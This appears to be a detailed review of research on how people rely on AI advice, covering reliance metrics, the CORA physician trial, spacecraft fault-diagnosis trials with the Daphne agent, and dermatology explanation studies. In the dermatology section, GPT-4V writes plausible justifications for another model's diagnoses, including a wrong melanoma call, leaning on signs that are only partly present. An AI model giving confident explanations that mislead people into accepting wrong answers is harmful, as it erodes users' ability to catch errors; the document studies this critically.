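How much people say they rely on an AI only loosely predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Scores tended to be lower among people who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the AI's explanations. A designer who chose the display with the highest scores could therefore choose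 the one that encouraged the least checking.

A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke had already found a gap between attitude and behaviour. Information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

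To find out whether operators can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to split the operators' decisions by whether the agent was right. Even a trust score that perfectly predicted how often operators follow the agent would not show this. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and two crew members both rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7 and follow 80% of its advice. One follows all of its right diagnoses and none of its wrong ones, while the other follows 80% of each. Their trust scores and overall reliance are identical, but only the first can tell good advice from bad.

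### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any right final answer as appropriate reliance. This gives the agent too much credit because it includes cases where the agent's advice changed nothing, such as when the commander already thought the sensor had drifted and the agent agreed.

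Another ten used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both count only the cases in which either the person or the agent, but not both, started with the right answer.

- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers corrected ÷ all wrong first answers when the agent was right
- **Relative self-reliance** = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers when the agent was wrong

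An ideal operator would score 100% on both measures. An operator who always followed the agent would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test CORA, an LLM assistant that searches medical texts and cites the passages behind its answer. The version in the trial ran on Llama-4 Scout. Working alone, each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

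The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in each kind of case.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 110/171 (64.3%), and relative self-reliance was 31/48 (64.6%). The physicians did not simply defer to CORA, but they gave up a right answer in about a third of the 48 cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong. The 12-point gain in accuracy does not show these losses. With so few cases, the true rate of self-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

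Neither measure covers the top and bottom rows of the table. In six cases, a physician abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. Six cases hardly matter here, but a trial should report all four rows, because the harm from a confusing explanation could show up in the top row.

### When the citations seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues also split the cases by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

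| | Wrong answers corrected when CORA was right | Right answers kept when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation did.

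The trial can't establish that convincing citations caused the physicians to defer. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody randomly assigned them good or bad citations. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the citations more generously. A physician who knew little about the disease could also have been more likely both to accept a citation and to change her mind. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

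The physicians also had reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw support in the citations and 65.8% when they didn't. But a signal that is useful on average can still be dangerous when it is wrong, as with the confidence figures in the income-guessing experiment.

Other explanations produce a similar trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people corrected more of their own errors when explanations included examples than when they showed only features. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw examples kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. A trial that reported only one of these measures would make examples look either helpful or harmful.

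Combining the measures doesn't solve the problem, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the combined score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the higher overall score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

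### Does the team beat its better member?

The physicians with CORA did not achieve complementary performance, which requires a team to outperform each of its members working alone. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians using it were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always copying its answers.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving team performance, even though the teams still did worse than the AI alone. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0%. When an AI is that much better, people improve just by agreeing with it more.

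Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model far weaker than current LLMs. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted text or a written argument.

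Teams of a person and an AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved on showing the answer and confidence alone. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, accuracy fell on beer reviews and logic questions but rose by 5% on book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were easy for people to spot.

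Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that complementary performance is uncommon. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), examines generative AI and covers 420 papers. Both use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples.

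| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results available for the second comparison | 370 | 171 |
| Link with explanations | None significant | Larger gains over the person alone |

In both, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The true shortfall may be slightly smaller, because using the higher of two noisy scores as the standard tends to make the standard a little too high.

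The averages also combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either member alone when the person was more accurate (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In one experiment, the AI scored 73% on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agent that helps a specialist may make a less experienced colleague's judgment worse, or at least the colleague and agent together may do worse than the agent alone.

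The newer finding about explanations is encouraging but weak. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those that included explanations may have differed in other ways. It also concerns gains over the person working alone, which people can achieve by accepting more advice from a strong AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check.

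There may be good reasons to keep a person involved even when the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. The law may require a physician to decide, and an agent that does well on a test set may encounter a fault it has never seen. In those cases, it is still useful to compare the team with the person working alone. But a hospital that claims its physicians act as a safeguard against the agent's errors should show that they catch more errors than they introduce.

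### The best score the team could have reached

A team's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much better the team could have done. In the CORA trial, the physician, the AI or both were right in 692 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 94.0%. No physician could do that reliably, because they can't know in advance who is right.

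*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer standard. The benchmark is the average score a perfectly rational decision-maker would get if they saw the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picked the answer with the higher expected score. The baseline is the average score from always choosing the person's answer or always choosing the AI's, whichever is higher.

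Suppose a crew member and an agent each diagnose the same 100 simulated faults, and in 40 of them exactly one of the two is right. In 20 of those 40 cases, the agent has data from every sensor and is right 18 times. In the other 20, a sensor is missing and the agent is right six times, so the crew member is right 14 times. She would get 24 of the 40 right by always following the agent and 16 by always ignoring it, so the baseline is the higher number, 24. Following the agent only when it has data from every sensor would get 18 + 14 = 32 right, which is the benchmark. She can therefore gain at most eight right answers by choosing well when to follow the agent.

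Suppose she follows the agent in 30 of the 40 cases and gets 26 right. The rational decision-maker would have followed it in 20, so she over-relies. If she had chosen the best 30 cases in which to follow it, she would have got 28 right. Guo and colleagues use this score of 28 to divide her shortfall into two parts.

- **Reliance loss**, from following the agent too often or too rarely: (32 − 28) / 8 = 50%
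- **Discrimination loss**, from following it in the wrong cases: (28 − 26) / 8 = 25%

The remaining 25% is the operator's gain over the baseline. This breakdown helps a designer decide what to fix. If the main problem is reliance loss, telling the operator how often the agent is right may help. If it is discrimination loss, the operator needs a clearer display, such as one that warns when a sensor is missing, or more reason to study the current display.

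The approach also changes how the CORA results look. When only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with a seemingly supportive citation and in 50 of 75 without one. A physician who knew only these rates should have followed CORA in both groups. The physicians kept 61 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected and gave up 17 right ones because of its errors. Under-reliance therefore lowered their accuracy more than the false reliance mentioned in the paper's title, and a wrong answer is just as bad for the patient in either case.

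This conclusion depends on how often CORA is wrong. The trial used only questions for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient, which made up less than half of the question bank. In ordinary practice CORA might well be wrong more often, and deferring to it would then lead to more errors.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation gives a perfectly rational person no new information, because it only repackages the case and the AI's advice. It can still help real people notice what matters. This argument holds only if the person can see everything the agent saw. If the crew member doesn't know that the agent never received the airflow reading, an explanation that mentions this gives her new information.

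### Running a trial

A trial of explanations for a diagnosing agent could follow these steps.

1. **Choose conditions that differ in one respect.** One group works alone, one sees the agent's diagnosis and confidence, and one also sees the explanation. Without the middle group, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The group working alone should also get a second look at each case, because people may correct some errors just by thinking again. The CORA trial had no such group, so reconsideration may explain part of its gain.
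2. **Choose cases with known causes, including some that the agent gets wrong.** Like the errors in practice cases, these should be real ones, shown with the agent's own explanations. Participants may know that the agent makes mistakes but not which cases contain them.
3. **Assign people to conditions at random** and vary the order of the cases.
4. **Record a diagnosis and a confidence rating before showing the advice.** Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this, and relative reliance can't be calculated without it.
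5. **Show the advice and record the final diagnosis, confidence and time.** Participants should learn the true cause only if operators would learn it in real use.
6. **Give the questionnaires at the end**, so that questions about trust don't prompt people to start checking.
7. **Analyse right and wrong advice separately**, using measures that the researchers chose before collecting the data.

Asking operators for an answer before they see the agent's diagnosis is a form of cognitive forcing, so the trial may underestimate over-reliance if the finished display will show the diagnosis immediately. Adding a group that sees the advice immediately would help to check this, although researchers could compare only the groups' final answers.

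The analysis also has to account for the similarity among one person's decisions. Sixteen answers from a physician who trusts everything provide less evidence than one answer from each of 16 physicians. Chanda and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their reliance measures by repeatedly resampling physicians, each with their full set of decisions, instead of single decisions. Another common method is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people differ from each other and how much cases do. Differences between cases matter because a trial with only two planted errors mostly measures how people respond to those two errors, however many people take part.

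Participants should resemble the eventual operators, but they rarely do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Trials of explanations are often too small to detect a serious fall in self-reliance. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new explanation lowers it from 65%, about the rate with CORA, to 50%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of relevant decisions in each group:

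n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

A decision is relevant only if the person's first answer was right and the agent was wrong. In the CORA trial, 48 of 736 decisions, or about one in 15, met this condition. At that rate, each group needs about 2,560 decisions in all. If each physician answers 16 questions, that requires 160 physicians per group and 320 in total, seven times as many as took part.

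A trial can be smaller if more errors are planted in it. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions, and physicians had started with the right answer in just over half of those. The table assumes that this share stays at just over half as errors become more common. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the last column multiplies the number needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them, assumed to be 0.1.

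| Agent wrong in | Relevant decisions per person | People per group, ignoring similarity | People per group, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% of cases | 1.0 | 160 | 160 |
| 25% of cases | 2.1 | 80 | 89 |
| 50% of cases | 4.2 | 40 | 53 |

Too many errors in a trial will teach people to distrust the agent, as they do in training, so their self-reliance may be higher than in real use. An error rate of 25% may be a reasonable compromise if the researchers report both this rate and the rate they expect in practice.

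Space agencies can't recruit 89 astronauts per group. They can have each person work under both conditions with different faults, which removes some of the variation between people, but what people learn in one condition may carry over to the other. A very small trial can still detect a large harm, since detecting a fall in self-reliance from 65% to 25% takes only about 21 relevant decisions per group. If such a trial finds no significant difference, though, the explanation could still be doing considerable harm.

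### Can language models take the place of people?

Since human participants are scarce and expensive, some researchers propose testing explanations on AI models instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier experiments with people for 14 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.8 Opus and Qwen3.5 122B. They compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

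The average correlation was 0.65. In the reliance experiment, people had judged incomes most accurately when the AI showed similar cases, less accurately with no AI, and least accurately when the AI highlighted important features. All 14 models correlated positively with this order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions can be ranked in only six ways and three of those correlate positively with the true order. Random guessing would therefore give a positive result half the time. Only four of the 14 models reproduced the order exactly, and for six the range of uncertainty included zero or negative values. Kenny and colleagues left a second reliance task out of their main results because the models were so accurate without advice that advice could improve their accuracy only a little.

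The test also measured overall accuracy, not whether the models rejected wrong advice. A model could rank three displays correctly by accuracy and still be much easier or harder to mislead than a physician, who has other alarms to deal with and is responsible for a patient. If the diagnosing agent is also an LLM, the surrogate may have the same weaknesses and accept the same false reasons.

Kenny and colleagues expect their method to complement user testing, not replace it. A designer with 20 versions of a display could reasonably use models to find confusing wording and choose a few versions to test with people. Before anyone uses models to estimate over-reliance, the models should reproduce both reliance measures from trials like CORA's on unseen cases, including the separate results for right and wrong advice.

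## What experiments in spaceflight and control rooms found

Daniel Selva's team at Texas A&M University has run trials on a problem much like the one in the cabin. Participants diagnose failures in a simulated life-support system with help from an agent called Daphne-AT (Daphne for short). The team first tested whether Daphne helped, then tested it with experienced crews in a NASA habitat, and later studied whether a diagnosis with an explanation worked better than a diagnosis alone. The trials are small, and the later results are more complicated than the early ones suggested.

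### How Daphne diagnoses a fault

Daphne reads live telemetry and checks whether each value is in its normal range. If the oxygen concentration drops too low, for instance, it alerts the crew, suggests causes and recommends a procedure. Much of its information is in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about equipment, faults and repairs. Selva and colleagues took most of these facts from procedures that crews in the NASA habitat already used.

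Each known fault has a signature, a pattern of readings that usually comes with it. In TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025), a podcast interview, Selva gives the example that if carbon dioxide rises while oxygen falls, the carbon dioxide removal assembly has probably failed. Other simulated faults include failures of fuel cells, electrolysis systems, the filters that remove trace contaminants, and the power distribution unit, which can disrupt many readings at once.

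The team began work on Daphne in 2018 with a language system that could answer only questions its builders had anticipated. By August 2025 an LLM answered the questions, mostly by querying the knowledge graph, which limits how much it can invent. Knestel (2025) describes a related design, NealAI, which uses one small LLM that runs locally and retrieves information about an experiment before it answers. A crew member on the International Space Station tried it while operating robots remotely. The trial showed that such an assistant is feasible but didn't involve diagnosing faults.

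The first version of Daphne couldn't use anything the crew told it, which seriously limited its diagnoses. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a signature that fits both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. The telemetry can't distinguish the two, but a crew member can look at the filter. The researchers planned a version that would ask her to look, combine her answer with the telemetry and update its diagnosis. Holding a portable sensor beside the fixed one in the cabin is the same kind of check.

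### Students with and without the agent

After a five-person pilot, the team ran its first full comparison with 12 participants, whose average age was about 25. In a virtual model of the NASA habitat, they had to detect, diagnose and resolve five faults with Daphne and five without it. Josan and colleagues report these averages, with standard errors in brackets.

| | With Daphne | Without Daphne | p-value |
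|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 (0.3) | 2.7 (0.4) | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.53 (6.67) | 65.97 (4.81) | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | 5.19 (0.56) | 4.41 (0.71) | 0.052 |

That is a large gain. If the p-value came from a paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 2.2 extra faults resolved out of five, and even the low end would matter to a crew. More than 70% of the participants considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

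The gain in situation awareness is much less certain. Selva and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all their results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But the p-value for situation awareness in the table is just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, and Texas A&M Engineering later reported that situation awareness did not change significantly.

This comparison tested the whole agent, before the team began studying explanations. Students did better with a working diagnostic assistant than without one, but the comparison can't show whether knowing the agent's reasons would have helped them further. The result also depends on what the students had without Daphne, which according to Selva was a manual of about ten pages describing the equipment, its typical faults and how to fix them. Searching the manual under time pressure is hard, so Daphne didn't have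 to be very good to improve on it.

### Experienced crews in a NASA habitat

The Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a mock spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where crews of four live for 45 days at a time. In the first mission of the Daphne study, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the agent and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again half with the agent and half without.

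Daphne's large advantage in the laboratory did not appear in HERA. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne had no significant effect on how long the HERA participants took to resolve faults. TWiT's *More AI in Space* (2025), a summary of the interview, calls the results with experienced crews "mixed", while Selva says the team did not see the benefit it had seen in the laboratory.

| | Laboratory | HERA |
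|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses |
| Time in the study | About two hours | Spread over a 45-day mission |
| Help without Daphne | Manual of about ten pages | One-page emergency chart |
| Effect of Daphne | More faults resolved, in less time | No significant effect on time |

Sources disagree on how many people took part. Josan (2024) reports 16 people in four missions, while Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four. Selva mentions two studies in HERA, which may account for the difference.

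The HERA participants had more experience than the students, more training on the equipment and more time to get used to Daphne. Any of these could have changed the result, and the trials can't separate their effects. Selva's leading hypothesis is that the emergency chart may be quicker than consulting an agent when a fault is simple or recurring. The chart lists faults beside their signatures and repair procedures, much like the charts that crews use on the space station. A crew member who sees high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity can look along the row and start the repair.

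This seems a better explanation than experience alone, because the chart and Daphne probably contained much of the same information. Daphne's knowledge came largely from HERA procedures, and the chart also matched signatures to procedures, so Daphne could add little to it.

Selva expects agents like Daphne to be more useful for complex or unknown faults. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the HERA result. An unknown fault has no row on the chart and no signature in the knowledge graph, so an agent that only matched signatures couldn't identify it either. To help, the agent would have to infer what could produce the readings from how the equipment works, or suggest a check that would narrow the possibilities. A fairer test would give crews the chart in both conditions and include faults on neither the chart nor the agent's list.

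HERA also revealed practical problems that had not appeared in the laboratory. Explanations that required typing were of little use to crew members whose hands were busy with equipment, so they needed to talk to Daphne and use a wake word to get its attention. Speech recognition got worse inside the habitat, probably because of echoes, and the developers had to help the software distinguish words such as "two" and "too". They eventually dropped the spoken and written language interface for that series of missions.

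Some of the HERA result may be noise, since each person faced only a few faults, which makes the estimate of the time saved imprecise. As Selva points out, everyone in HERA knew that nobody would suffocate if they got the diagnosis wrong, so neither setting shows how people use the agent when they are afraid.

### What the HERA trust scores can support

HERA participants working in crews trusted Daphne about as much as students in the laboratory did, so lower trust may not explain why experienced crews got less from it. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average scores on Jian's trust scale of 30.60 (standard error 3.14) for the HERA participants in crews and 30.67 (2.83) for the students. The same HERA participants averaged 25.95 (3.03) when working alone.

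The average scores for working alone and working in a crew differ by 4.65 points. If the two sets of scores had come from different people, the standard error of that difference would be √(3.03² + 3.14²), or about 4.36, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 13. Testing the same 16 people in both conditions can make the estimate more precise, but a paired test would reach the usual threshold for significance only if people's two scores correlated at about 0.75 or higher, and the averages alone don't show whether they did.

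Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The crew members worked alone first, then together on harder faults. Their trust in Daphne might have risen because they discussed its advice with each other, had already practised with it, or needed it more. Each crew's ratings also came from shared sessions, so the 16 ratings provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

The students' score is 4.72 points above that of HERA participants working alone, with a standard error of about 4.15, so this difference could also easily be due to chance. Selva says that trust in Daphne varied between individuals but did not differ significantly between the laboratory and HERA groups. The trust scores therefore don't firmly support the idea that professionals ignored the agent because they distrusted it.

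### Explanations from good and bad agents

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* that explanations might help establish trust and make crews more likely to follow the agent's recommendations. This is desirable only when the recommendations are right, so the team's next experiment also varied the quality of the agent.

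In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and people's confidence in their answers, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness.

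The most worrying result is that explanations raised trust, but participants did not trust a better agent detectably more. A crew that responded this way could come to place more trust in a poor agent that explains itself than in a good one that doesn't.

The evidence is stronger for explanations than for accuracy. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. But each participant worked with only one level of accuracy, so they had to compare different people to study its effect, in groups of about ten if the groups were equal. With groups that small, a comparison of two has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust. Participants also had no better or worse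 agent to compare theirs with. Their confidence did vary with accuracy, so they may have noticed something about the quality of the advice that the trust questionnaire didn't capture.

The performance result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people got better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. The study counted correctly diagnosed faults, a number that can rise even if explanations only make people follow more advice, right or wrong. Suppose three agents are right in 90%, 65% and 40% of cases. Without explanations, people follow 60% of both the right and the wrong advice, and when they reject advice they find the true cause half the time. With explanations, they follow 80% of both.

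| Agent right in | Correct diagnoses out of 10, without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 7.4 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| 65% of cases | 5.9 | 6.2 | +0.3 |
| 40% of cases | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

These imaginary participants score 0.3 more on average with explanations, although they can't tell good advice from bad in either session. An average over all three groups therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. If explanations helped the group with the least accurate agent as much as the others, people were probably using them to catch mistakes. If the benefit shrank or reversed as the agent's accuracy fell, the explanations were mostly persuading them.

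### Explanations when the agent is unsure

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had participants diagnose spacecraft faults in two sessions. Daphne gave basic explanations in one session, describing the likelihood of a cause in qualitative terms, and advanced explanations in the other, with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Both sessions had equal numbers of faults with high and low uncertainty in Daphne's diagnosis.

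High uncertainty lowered people's scores on every measure, including performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. Advanced explanations improved performance most when uncertainty was high.

The fall in performance is unsurprising, since faults that are ambiguous to the agent are usually ambiguous to people too. People were right to trust and rely on Daphne less if it was wrong more often on the uncertain faults. Trust fell in this experiment but showed no clear link with accuracy in the 2025 experiment, possibly because people can see doubt on the screen but have to infer an agent's overall accuracy from its record. Another possible reason is that this experiment compared people with themselves, which makes differences easier to detect.

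The advanced explanations changed two things at once, so a designer who wants to copy them will have trouble knowing which part to copy. The table shows the four possible combinations, using wording invented for the cabin.

| | Without detailed reasons | With detailed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood in words** | Basic: "Sensor drift is likely. A saturated bed is also likely." | Not in the experiment: "Both are likely. The high reading favours the bed, but drift is more common." |
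| **Likelihood in numbers** | Not in the experiment: "Sensor drift 51%, saturated bed 46%." | Advanced: "Sensor drift 51%, saturated bed 46%. The high reading favours the bed, but drift is more common." |

The effect may have come from the numbers alone, which showed people how close two causes were, or from the reasons alone, which showed which evidence favoured each cause. People may also need both. The difference matters in an emergency because two percentages take a moment to read, while a detailed justification takes much longer. Testing numbers alone, reasons alone, both and neither would settle the question.

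The better explanations helped less when uncertainty was low, which is also unsurprising. If one cause is far more likely than the others, a person who accepts the top diagnosis will nearly always be right, which leaves little room for improvement. The result supports keeping the display short when one cause clearly leads and giving more detail when two are close, provided that the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated. If the agent assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, the crew would get the shortest explanation when they needed a longer one.

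### From the habitat to the control room

Nuclear plant operators are more like HERA crew members than students, because they have long training and written procedures for the alarms that engineers expected. The HERA result suggests that an agent may add little when it only repeats those procedures.

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) argue in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* that a diagnostic tool's effectiveness depends heavily on whether operators can understand and trust what it reports. The Daphne experiments support part of this argument, since people diagnosed more faults correctly with explanations. But trust also rose with explanations and did not clearly follow the agent's accuracy, which is a reason to treat understanding and trust as separate goals.

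Industrial plants also make it harder to say what a correct explanation is. Li and Groth, in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, note that a model may detect that something is abnormal but still confuse the root cause with its symptoms, or misrepresent how a fault spreads. Suppose a cooling pump slows down, so flow falls, the temperature rises, and a second system shuts itself off. An attribution method may rank temperature first because it may be the strongest signal in the data, even though the operator needs to fix the pump. Li and Groth want diagnostic reasoning to follow causes and make physical sense. They report no experiment, but their argument identifies a weakness in any trial that uses only single, isolated faults. Selva's team faced the same problem and added cascading and simultaneous failures to make its scenarios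 more realistic.

Factory inspection is a less useful guide, although *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes AI as already widely used to help people find defects in manufactured products. An inspector can usually look at the product to check for a scratch the agent highlighted, but a control-room operator often can't see the pump, and the sensor that monitors it may be the part that has failed.

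SafeTeam (2025), an aviation project on digital assistants, has developed a framework to help people without expertise in human factors consider how an assistant affects its users. The framework includes ways to measure the effect and could make trials more common. The Daphne results suggest that designers should choose what to compare an agent with as carefully as they choose the measures, since the same agent looked excellent compared with a ten-page manual but ordinary compared with a one-page chart.

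In a plant, the natural comparison for an agent is the procedure that operators already follow, but the mix of faults in the trial matters just as much. Suppose written procedures cover 95 of every 100 alarms. If a trial samples alarms at their usual rate, 95% of its cases will compare the agent with a good checklist. If the agent is meant for the other 5%, researchers have to include many more of those alarms and report their results separately.

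## What experiments with clinicians found

Hospitals can recruit far more participants than space agencies, so clinical trials can test explanations in ways that Selva's team could not. In these trials, explanations misled lay people, made no clear difference to primary care physicians, and seemed to help radiologists a good deal. Much of the difference between these results comes from how accurate the advice was and how well people could check it.

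### Moles and skin diseases

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures. In one part of the trial, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses. Each participant judged 12 images. Image-recognition models supplied the advice, which was right 83% of the time for the lay people and about 79% of the time for the physicians.

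The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The simplest showed only the model's answer and confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM from 2023 that can interpret images.

GPT-4V received the other model's diagnosis and wrote reasons for it. It had no access to the steps that produced the diagnosis, though its explanations could still be plausible. In one case the other model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

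The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points. They averaged 69.7% without it.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as happens when people follow more advice without getting better at judging it. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and even the poor ones had an effect. When the AI was right, low-quality LLM text helped lay people about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did.

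LLM explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same for other AIs, people would be more accurate with the LLM explanation than with the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Lay people would do worse with a less accurate AI than with no AI, with or without the explanation. So on a simple count of errors, the persuasive LLM explanation would be better than the bare answer whenever the AI is worth using.

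Counting correct answers is the wrong way to measure accuracy on melanoma, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. The AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11 percentage points. Since half of the images showed melanomas, the overall gain implies that accuracy on the melanomas rose by only about one point.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have made GPT-4V's tone more confident. A more tentative explanation might have misled people less.

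### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The task was hard because they had only a photograph and could have named any of hundreds of diseases. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its answer and 17.7 points when an LLM explanation came with it.

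Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. Their average was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4 points in favour of the explanation.

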